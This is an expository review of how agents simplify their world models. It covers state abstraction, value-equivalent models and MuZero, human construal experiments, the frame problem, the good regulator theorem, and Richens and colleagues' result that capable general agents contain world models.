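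where $|S|$ is the number of states. This bound is much weaker because small errors in the probability of entering each group add up over many groups. For the robot with 400 states, it guarantees something only if the tolerance is below about three millionths.

These are worst cases, and merging often loses far less reward. In one of Abel and colleagues' test environments, the agent has to reach the top of a grid, and its column makes no difference. A grid of 10 rows and 4 columns shrinks from 40 states to 10 with no loss of reward, and a grid with a million columns would also shrink to 10. In a randomly generated environment of 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging removed none of them. Approximate merging reduced the number of states smoothly, with a gradual loss of reward, because many policies were nearly optimal.

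In a task where a taxi delivers passengers, merging situations didn't reduce performance until the tolerance passed about 0.025, when performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the taxi can't earn any reward once merging removes a detail it needs to complete the delivery. An agent that keeps simplifying its model until it notices a drop in performance may therefore get no warning before a large drop.

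Grouping states by their action values is also circular. Abel and colleagues solved each task in full to find out which states have similar action values, but a small agent simplifies its model because it can't solve the task in full. It can compare dynamics and rewards without solving the task, which makes that criterion useful despite its weaker guarantee. Walsh and colleagues suggest that solving a few tasks in full may be worthwhile if the agent can use the same simplification in many later ones.

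### Models that are right about value

State abstraction simplifies a world by merging its states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a more general approach and compare whole models by what an agent will use them for. An agent often plans by starting with a rough estimate $v$ of how good each state is and improving it by looking one step ahead. For a policy $\pi$, the improved estimate is

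$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of estimates, if it always produces the same improved estimates as the environment would. It need only predict what changes the value of the plans the agent considers.

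Such a model can be false. Suppose the robot's model has lift B always opening two minutes from the desk. It never does, but the model gives the correct average time, so it is as good as the truth for a robot trying to minimise that average. Now suppose a parcel is worthless unless it reaches the desk within two minutes of leaving the lift. The robot always succeeds with lift A and succeeds half the time with lift B, but the model predicts certain success with both.

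Each new policy or value function can rule out models in this way. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly the set of possible models shrinks. For the robot with 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 numbers that can vary freely. If the model has to be right about all four actions for ten value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, up to 36,000 of those numbers can still vary. With 100 such functions, only the true model remains. An agent can therefore simplify its model a great deal if it has few goals, but not at all if it must be ready for every goal.

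Grimm and colleagues tested whether this freedom helps a small agent by limiting the capacity of their models and comparing two ways of training them. One trained the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and the other trained it for value equivalence. In a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object, agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better at every capacity, with the largest advantage when capacity was most limited. Some of these experiments trained the models using the true value functions of randomly chosen policies, which a real learner would not have. But agents with value-equivalent models also did better when the training used functions that the agent itself could represent.

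### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero had to learn the model it used to search through possible moves, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero used the true rules of the game. MuZero set a record on a collection of Atari video games and reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

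MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. Its dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a reward. Its prediction network takes a hidden state and returns an estimate of the value and a set of promising moves. Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game went later, and the suggested moves with those found by a longer search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no part of this training requires the hidden states to reproduce what was on the screen. If the background of a video game changed colour without affecting play, training would not push MuZero to represent the change. Its creators write that it can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

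Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as a practical, approximate use of value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. The researchers trained dozens of MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft or play Atari Breakout. The agents' models predicted reward almost perfectly over very short periods, but their errors grew over longer ones, even for the behaviour that had supplied their training data. The researchers also tested the models on every possible series of four or eight actions. The less likely an agent was to choose a series, the worse its model predicted the reward.

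This limits how much an agent can improve by planning. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model undervalues a good plan, searching longer will not reveal it. He and colleagues then removed the suggested moves and value estimates that normally guide MuZero's search, so the search relied on the model alone. It failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout, and in the pole game it did much worse than a search with the true rules. The suggested moves apparently both save time and keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate. These results concern one algorithm and three games with no element of chance, so they don't show that every value-equivalent model has the same weakness.

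Chance causes a further problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that when a model predicts by drawing outcomes at random, MuZero's training method favours models with little variation, even if their values are wrong. For example, lift B might take the robot one minute or three with equal probability, and training might penalise the squared difference between the time a model draws and the time the robot takes. A perfect model draws one or three minutes with equal probability, so it is wrong by two minutes half the time and its average penalty is 2. A model that always predicts two and a half minutes has an average penalty of only 1.25, even though the true average time is two minutes. The paper proposes a correction that removes this bias.

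### One task or many

MuZero's model depends entirely on the rewards it trained on, so a change of goal can make the model useless even if nothing else in the environment changes. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tested such a change on DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct images as well as predict rewards. They trained it in four mazes and a box-pushing puzzle, then moved the goal to the opposite side. DreamerV3 could retrain on its old experience with the new rewards filled in, but it adapted only in the smallest maze, and only when the whole model could change. In two of the other environments it had not mastered the original task either, so its failures there are weak evidence about transfer.

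Tamassia and colleagues built an alternative that estimates a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from these alone. A designer can then replace the old reward formula with a new one. When training included the correct values of these properties, the system adapted almost immediately in all five environments, without any new experience. Without any retraining, it succeeded in 75.6% of its planning tests, compared with 79.3% for the same search with a perfect simulator. But the designer can only set goals that the chosen properties can express, so coordinates alone would not help with a request to report the colour of a lamp.

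MuZero can transfer some of what it learns to new tasks, even though it depends on its training rewards. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), it did better than a learner without a model on simulated robot tasks that neither had practised. The paper still suggests that value-equivalent models may suit new tasks poorly, because their training can give too much weight to features that mattered in the old ones.

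Training a model to predict everything does not guarantee transfer either. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from recordings of experts to predict what happens next, whether or not it affects reward. In one task, the expert pushes a block to a target. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards the block, so a model can predict these recordings well while ignoring which action the expert took. The model then fails when an agent uses it to avoid the block, although every position and every movement had appeared in the recordings. When Nam and colleagues fed in different actions, the predictions changed least in situations where the experts had behaved most uniformly. Baltieri and colleagues had warned of this confusion of habits with environment.

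Some of these failures came from misreading images, so Nam and colleagues also gave models the exact positions of everything that mattered. Planning for new goals then worked well when the agent only had to move through free space. It still got worse when the agent had to handle objects, and prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger there than in the original tasks.

An agent that expects new tasks can keep more detail than its present task needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends learning reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the effects of actions, and adapting it to each task. Walsh and colleagues propose a cautious rule, which is to solve a sample of tasks and keep every variable that any of them needed. The rule works if the sample is large enough. If one task in 100 concerns the lamp, a robot that samples 20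 tasks has an 82% chance of never meeting one, and would then drop the colour. With 300 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees that cover a distribution of tasks. The more varied the tasks, the less an agent can leave out. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this point with theorems about agents that can pursue many goals.

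Keeping a detail takes far fewer numbers when it changes independently of everything else. If the lamp changes colour by itself, the robot can keep its table of 10,000 numbers per action and add a separate table of 16 for how the lamp changes from each colour to the next, instead of returning to 400 states and 160,000 numbers per action. Nam and colleagues make a similar point about learning. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, an agent can predict combinations it has never seen, as long as it has seen each of those small sets of variables in training. A robot that has learned how driving drains its battery can apply this in a corridor it has never entered. Such predictions are harder when objects touch, because the effect of a push depends on the positions of the robot and the object together.

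## How people decide which objects to represent when they plan

Someone crossing a crowded room to reach the door plans around a few pieces of furniture and ignores the rest. If they were heading for the window, they might plan around different pieces. A construal is a temporary, simplified version of a task that contains only some of its objects. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for which objects a construal should contain and tested it on 825 people who planned routes through mazes.

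### Value-guided construal

The planner chooses a set of objects $c$, works out the best plan $\pi_c$ for a world that contains only those objects, and then follows that plan in the real world. The value of the set is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the total reward the plan earns in the real world and $|c|$ is the number of objects in the set. Ho and colleagues call choosing the set with the highest value "value-guided construal". The real world has to supply the score because a plan can look perfect in the simplified world and still fail. Someone who leaves the couch out of their construal may plan a short path that runs straight into it.

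Suppose a maze has five columns and three rows. The person starts at S and wants to reach G, and the squares A, B and C are blocked:

```
.  .  B  .  C
S  .  A  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
```

Each step carries a penalty of 1, and so does each obstacle in the construal. If the plan leads into an obstacle, the person stays put and keeps trying. The model weights each step's penalty 1% less than the one before, so even an endless series of steps adds up to a penalty of only 100.

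| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Value of the plan | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes straight ahead and gets stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| B | Goes straight ahead and gets stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| A | Takes the lower route half the time, otherwise gets stuck at B | about −53 | about −54 |
| A and B | Takes the lower route, in six steps | −6 | −8 |
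| A, B and C | Takes the lower route, in six steps | −6 | −9 |

The best construal contains A and B. The person never goes near B, but if they left it out of the construal, they might choose the upper route. The best construal omits C, even though it is right next to the goal, because leaving it out doesn't change the plan.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives construals with higher value a higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. With the setting Ho and colleagues fixed in advance, a construal whose value is 1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. The model therefore predicts that people will almost never represent C.

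### What people noticed and remembered

Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles and a plus-shaped wall in the middle. In the first experiment, people steered a dot to the goal and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Since the obstacles stayed on the screen, these ratings might partly reflect what people noticed while moving. In the second experiment, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand.

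Awareness ratings depend on how well people can observe their own thinking, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles like B, which affect the choice of route but lie far from the best path. After each maze, half of the participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. In two further experiments, the obstacles were invisible until people moved the mouse over them, one at a time. This let the researchers record what people looked at during planning instead of asking about it later.

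The table below shows how much of the variation between obstacles the model explained. The figures are for a version of the model in which the planner can add and drop obstacles partway through, with noise settings that Ho and colleagues fitted to each measure.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay visible | 161 | Awareness | 53% |
| Obstacles disappear | 162 | Awareness | 44% |
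| Critical mazes | 78 | Correct recall | 87% |
| Critical mazes | 78 | Awareness | 74% |
| Mouse, first set of mazes | 167 | Whether people uncovered it | 42% |
| Mouse, critical mazes | 179 | Whether people uncovered it | 61% |

People might remember an obstacle because it stands out, or because they steered past it. Ho and colleagues therefore tested two other groups who did not have to plan. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to explain the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers.

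Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the path and the number of times two standard search algorithms hit it. Value-guided construal was the best or second-best single predictor on every measure. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people represent some obstacles and neglect others roughly as the model predicts, but they don't show how people work out which ones to represent.

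### The problem of knowing what to ignore

Ho and colleagues' program found the best construal by trying every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and the program solved the maze for each one and tested the resulting plan in the full maze. Thirty objects would have more than a billion subsets. Ho and colleagues say they do not mean this search as a description of what people do. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call the result paradoxical, because finding the best simplification takes more work than planning with every object included. It seems that one has to consider an object to know that it is irrelevant.

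In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower difficulty, which they called the frame problem. They wanted programs to deduce the effects of actions using formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting a thing changes its colour, and moving a thing changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because it has no rule that moving a thing leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer could add such rules, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program would need almost 100,000 of them.

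A better solution is to assume, as a general rule, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers developed logics in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions, and the narrow problem is more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A program that uses the rule can leave most of its beliefs unchanged, but it still has to work out which ones its action has affected.

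The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this wider problem famous in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it doesn't work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb, so it pulls both out of the room. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing the irrelevant ones.

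One reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a robot could use rules of thumb and accept some mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how to choose the rules. He argued that anything an agent knows could turn out to matter to any decision, so nobody can specify in advance what is relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, saw a regress, because what is relevant depends on the context, but an agent can recognise the context only by picking out its relevant features. Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone thinks to search for that combination.

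Fodor pointed out that whether most things stay the same when an agent acts depends on how the agent describes the world. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon. An agent therefore needs a sensible set of concepts before it can assume that its actions leave most things unchanged.

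*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) goes further and concludes that agency and cognition are not computational. Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, whereas living things face ill-defined ones. An organism therefore has to settle what is relevant before it can apply any rules of inference, and they argue that all organisms can do this, from bacteria to humans. Jaeger has also said in a talk that no algorithm can solve the problem of relevance, and that living things solve it through the processes that build and maintain them. A blog review of the paper objects that the argument relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out less conventional ways of processing information.

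The maze experiments can't settle this dispute, because Ho and colleagues gave their program the goal and a list of the seven obstacles. But the argument from ill-defined problems is also incomplete. It shows that an algorithm needs a starting point, but not that an agent has to examine everything before it can ignore some of it. An agent might get its starting point from evolution, training or its surroundings.

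### Adding objects only when the plan runs into them

Chen and colleagues propose that people start with almost nothing in their construal and add objects while they imagine carrying out a plan. In their "just-in-time" model, a person repeatedly imagines the next part of the plan, checks the visible scene just ahead for anything in the way, and adds whatever they find to the construal. The person looks for a new path if the current one is blocked, and tends to forget objects they haven't used for a while.

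In the small maze above, the model starts with an empty grid and plans a path straight to the goal. After one imagined step it finds A in the next square, adds it, and plans a way round. The upper and lower routes are now equally long. If it tries the lower one first, it reaches the goal without representing B. If it tries the upper one first, it soon finds B, adds it and turns back. It never represents C on either route. It therefore represents one or two obstacles, while value-guided construal always represents two. It never compares construals or lists things to ignore.

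Chen and colleagues first tested the just-in-time model on Ho and colleagues' data. For memory in the critical mazes, it did almost equally well as value-guided construal, with correlations with people's answers of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively. The difference was larger in the mouse experiments. In predicting which obstacles people uncovered, the just-in-time model had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two sets of mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

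In a new experiment, 220 people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles, then tried to recall where some of the obstacles had been. Again both theories did well. Chen and colleagues then tested 50 more people on scenes for which the theories made opposite predictions. Some obstacles were certain to be hit but made no difference to which of five bins the ball would land in. Others had only an even chance of being hit, but would change the bin if they were. People remembered the harmless obstacles better, whereas value-guided construal predicts that people will neglect them, since leaving them out doesn't change the answer. Across the obstacles, people's memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and −0.65 with value-guided construal.

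A further check with 100 people used pairs of scenes that looked almost the same, except that the entrance and exit of a "teleporter" were swapped, which sent the ball down a different path. People remembered the same obstacle better when it lay on the ball's path, and their memory for obstacles the ball missed was no better than chance. Their memory therefore depended on the imagined motion and not just on the layout of the picture.

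These results suggest that people's construals are largely a by-product of imagining what will happen. They can include objects that don't affect the outcome and miss objects that would matter only on a route the person never considered. Building construals this way is still efficient. Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time model with three alternatives in 40 randomly generated mazes, varying the penalties for computation and for representing objects. The just-in-time model gave the best overall result in most cases. Value-guided construal was best only when computation had no penalty and representation had a low one. Including every obstacle from the start was best when the penalty was high for computation and low for representation.

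A robot that worked this way might have survived Dennett's bomb. If it imagined pulling the wagon and checked what moved, it would find the bomb without considering the walls. But this works only because the bomb is in plain view on the wagon. If a wire connected the wagon to a bomb in another room, looking along the imagined path might not reveal it. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, too, the scene stays still and in view, objects affect each other only when they are close, and the instructions say which object to follow. The model is therefore an answer to Fodor only when everything that matters is near the imagined action. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to also rely on experience, such as their knowledge of landmarks in their home town.

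### Attention and the demands of the task

Where objects are on the screen also affects what people represent. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and ran a new one with 35 people, tracking their eye movements. Even after the researchers allowed for how much each obstacle mattered, people were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, and less aware of it if they were aware of the obstacles furthest away. Attention seems to work somewhat like a spotlight, taking in whatever is close to its target.

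The researchers added this effect to value-guided construal by averaging the model's prediction for each obstacle with its predictions for other obstacles within three squares. The new version fitted people's reports better in all three experiments. In the new experiment, it helped only when the important obstacles were spread over both halves of the screen. When the important obstacles were all on one side, people's construals were already closer to the ideal, and people solved the maze faster. A reviewer suggested that people might instead be tracing the path with their attention. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that people often represented obstacles far from the path, but accepted that they couldn't rule out some tracing.

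An irrelevant object can therefore enter someone's plan because it is next to a relevant one. Researchers working on attention-aware inverse planning try to infer this kind of bias from people's actions. The bias did little visible harm in these mazes. People solved 95% of them within 20 seconds and by a path close to the shortest, and they were faster when their reports were further from the ideal construal. Such easy mazes can reveal what people represent, but they are a poor test of whether a better construal leads to better decisions.

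People can also hold more detail when a task requires it. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) showed people 49 circles in four colours for half a second, then asked them which of two colours, or which of all four, was the most common. In an earlier study, people's answers fitted a model that kept only the colour that seemed most common. But the most common colour was always one of the options in that study, so people had little reason to remember the others.

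Lee and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 30 people, and made the other colours increasingly important. In the first, the one-colour model fitted best, but by too little to mean much. In the second, the four colours appeared 20, 17, 9 and 3 times. Someone who remembered the two most common colours could answer every question except a choice between the two rarest, and a model that kept two colours fitted best. In the third, half of the questions were a choice between the two rarest colours, and a model that kept information about all four was about a million times as likely as the two-colour model.

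The experiments differed in their colours, questions and length, and each used different people, so we can't attribute the change to the demands of the task alone. The order of the parts also mattered in the second experiment. People who began with the easier questions seemed to keep using two colours when the questions became harder. For people who began with the harder questions, the two-colour and four-colour models fitted the hard part about equally well. People may therefore keep using a construal that suited one task when the next task needs more detail.

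### What to represent before the goal is known

In all of these experiments people knew what kind of task they faced. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, consider an agent that has to decide which concepts to keep for tasks it has not yet met. The agent builds a model for each environment and carries a library of reusable concepts from one environment to the next. Dai and colleagues propose that it should value "representational empowerment", which they define as

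$$\mathcal{R}_T(z) = \sup_{\rho}\; I(U;\, Z_T \mid Z_0 = z)$$

Here $z$ is the agent's present model and library, $U$ is a series of $T$ edits to them, such as adding or removing a concept, and $Z_T$ is the result. $I$ is the mutual information between the edits and the result, and $\rho$ is the way of choosing edits that makes $I$ largest. An agent's representational empowerment would be 3 bits if it could reliably turn its present model into any of eight different ones, and zero if every edit left it with the same model. To test the idea, Dai and colleagues count two models as different only if those models let the agent achieve different goals.

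When there are too many possible concepts to compare, their program uses a simpler score. It adds up how much a new concept raises the chance of achieving each of a sample of goals that are currently out of reach, multiplies the total by the probability that the concept is valid, and subtracts a penalty for keeping it. Suppose two concepts each have a penalty of 0.5 and a 0.9 probability of being valid. A general concept, such as fetching a key before going on, might raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.8 for one goal and from 0 to 0.5 for another. Its score is 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.67, so the program keeps it. A concept for picking up an object at one particular spot might raise the chance for a single goal from 0 to 0.4. Its score is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.14, so the program drops it even though it helps with that goal.

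Dai and colleagues looked for a similar preference in 70 people, who explored how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step, people chose whether to observe the flasks in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were less reliable. At the end of each task, people had to achieve goals such as bringing one flask to a certain weight. They chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and they moved towards medium over the four tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than a rule that seeks as much information as possible. People who chose medium more often achieved slightly more goals, but this correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show that the choice of detail was the cause.

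Simulations gave stronger evidence, because the researchers could set the rule each learner followed. Learners that chose their level of detail by representational empowerment scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering the causes in new tasks, while learners that sought information scored 0.43. The best level of detail depended on how much a learner could observe. When coarse observations were the most reliable, learners with 1,000 trials still chose fine detail 91% of the time, because they could average out the errors. Learners with only 20 trials chose coarse detail 59% of the time.

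In a final test, a language model invented concepts while playing two simple grid games. When the system used the score to choose which concepts to keep, it succeeded in 47% and 48% of attempts in environments it had not trained on. A version that kept every reliable concept succeeded in 3% and 6%. Dai and colleagues call these results preliminary because they cover only two kinds of game.

The method depends heavily on the goals an agent can think of. In one new environment, the system had to put one object next to another and a third next to a fourth. It succeeded less than 15% of the time, as did every other method. The language model had proposed practice goals only about single objects or the agent itself, so even if it had invented the concept "next to", none of those goals would have made it worth keeping.

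## What an agent must model in order to act well

A small agent can leave most of its world out of its model, but it may have to get some things right to act well. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the best-known claim of this kind. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Engineers had treated building a model of the system as one of many ways to design a regulator, but Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates.

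### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It covers only regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", where success is measured by how little the outcome varies. Suppose a heater has three settings and the weather outside is mild, cold or freezing. If one setting keeps the room steadiest in cold weather, a regulator gains nothing by sometimes choosing another. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same weather in the same way. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed rule as the model because it matches each kind of weather to a heater setting.

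But the rule could give the same setting for all three. In a room so well insulated that the lowest setting is always best, a heater left on that setting would count as a model of the weather. Jonathan Richens and colleagues raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed rule as evidence that an agent has a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof leaves out regulators that are more complicated than necessary, so it doesn't cover "every" good regulator.

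Virgo and colleagues repair the claim by changing what counts as a model. In their version, an agent has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change as a reasoner's beliefs would. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Every minute, a thermostat senses whether the temperature is at least 21 degrees and turns the heater off if it is and on if it isn't. The aim is to keep the room between 19 and 23 degrees.

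An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 to 22 degrees while the heater is on, and at 20 to 23 degrees while it is off. A minute of heating raises a room at 19 to 22 degrees to 20 to 23. If the sensor now reads below 21, the temperature must be 20, which falls within the "on" belief. If it reads 21 or more, the temperature must be 21 to 23, which falls within the "off" belief, though that belief is a little vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out the truth.

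In general, let $x$ be the agent's state and $y$ the state of its environment. The observer picks a set $R$ of pairs $(x,y)$ that are all acceptable, such that a system that starts in $R$ stays in $R$. The attributed belief in state $x$ is

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent can regulate its environment if and only if an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs which imply that its goal is always met. This holds for every good regulator, however complicated, as long as nothing happens by chance.

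The model depends partly on the observer, who decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which set $R$ to use. If the heater starts on and the room starts at 20 degrees, the temperature alternates between 20 and 21 forever. A different observer could then say that the thermostat is certain of the temperature, believing it to be 20 whenever the heater is on and 21 whenever it is off, and nothing inside the thermostat determines which observer is right.

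The model may also be trivial. A doorstop does its job without sensing or changing anything. The theorem lets an observer say that the doorstop believes the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective change with each discovery and track what the detective knows. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, because many systems do well with a model as trivial as the doorstop's.

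### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view to Conant and Ashby in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". Richens and colleagues summarise his view as the claim that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that respond directly to what they perceive. A later historical study with the same title quotes Brooks as saying that critics often accused him of advocating "absolutely no representation". It also quotes a passage about the assumption he opposed, that a robot needs an objective model with an entry for each thing in the world.

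This approach suits an agent with limited capacity. A robot that looks for a paper cup whenever it enters the lobby needn't remember where the cup was, and its information is never out of date. But the robot learns only about the present by looking. To choose between a lift and a ramp, it needs some way to respond to what will happen after it chooses.

Engineers have since built capable "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without being trained to predict what will happen. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such agents learn a model anyway.

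### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues define an agent by how well it performs, and assume nothing about how it works. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also be to complete any one of several sequences.

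A bounded agent has a maximum goal depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time.

To find out a transition probability, an experimenter gives the agent a goal that forces it to bet. Suppose a lift comes with probability 0.8 whenever a robot calls it. The experimenter asks the robot to do one of two things:

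- raise its left arm, then call the lift 50 times and have it come at most $k$ times
- raise its right arm, then call the lift 50 times and have it come more than $k$ times

The robot can't influence how often the lift comes, so it does best by raising the arm that matches the likelier result. When $k$ is 39, the lift has a 42% chance of coming at most 39 times and a 58% chance of coming more often, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When $k$ is 40, the chances are 56% and 44%, and it raises its left. The experimenter increases $k$ from zero, sees the robot switch arms at 40, and estimates the probability as 40/50, or 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.25 might still raise the wrong arm at 40, because 44% is more than three quarters of 56%. It would then switch at 41, giving an estimate of 0.82, but it couldn't switch before 40 or after 41.

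The experimenter can use the robot's choices to work out how often the lift really comes, without looking inside the robot or watching a lift. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. The model they recover describes the real world, whereas older theorems, such as Savage's, fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not resemble the world.

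### How accurate the model has to be

Let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate that the experimenter gets from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The goal about the lift has a depth of 101, with one step for the arm and two for each of the 50 attempts. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the denominator is 90, so the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.07. The bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, even for an agent with a high failure rate. The same bound holds at a depth of 901 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

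For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most about 0.005. This bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent need not distinguish an event that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens. In the test with 50 attempts, even a perfect robot would make the same choices for any probability between zero and about 0.014. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the true probability, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would need goals with about 111 attempts if the probability is 0.5, and about 111,000 if it is 0.001.

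A competent agent can therefore leave rare events out of its model. Suppose each lift ride has a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming the doors and ruining the robot's task, while the ramp is always safe. Over 50 rides the chance of a jam is about 5%, so a robot whose model omits jams would still be within a failure rate of 0.1. Over 5,000 rides the chance is more than 99%, so a robot with tasks that long has to model jams. The definition of a bounded agent treats a failure that injures someone the same as a late delivery, so an agent can meet it while ignoring the rare accidents that people care about most.

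An agent with only immediate goals may not need a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to reach its goal with its next action, even perfect choices reveal no limits on any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. For instance, if two buttons are equally likely to bring the lift, pressing either is a perfect choice whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%. The theorem therefore does not count against Brooks's approach as long as each step can be judged on its own.

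### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices alone. The average errors were as follows:

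| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition of a bounded agent with a failure rate below 1. The method still worked, which suggests that doing well on average may be enough. Making the goals deeper eventually stopped helping, presumably because the agents' own knowledge limited the results. An agent with 500 steps of experience had tried each action in each state only five times on average.

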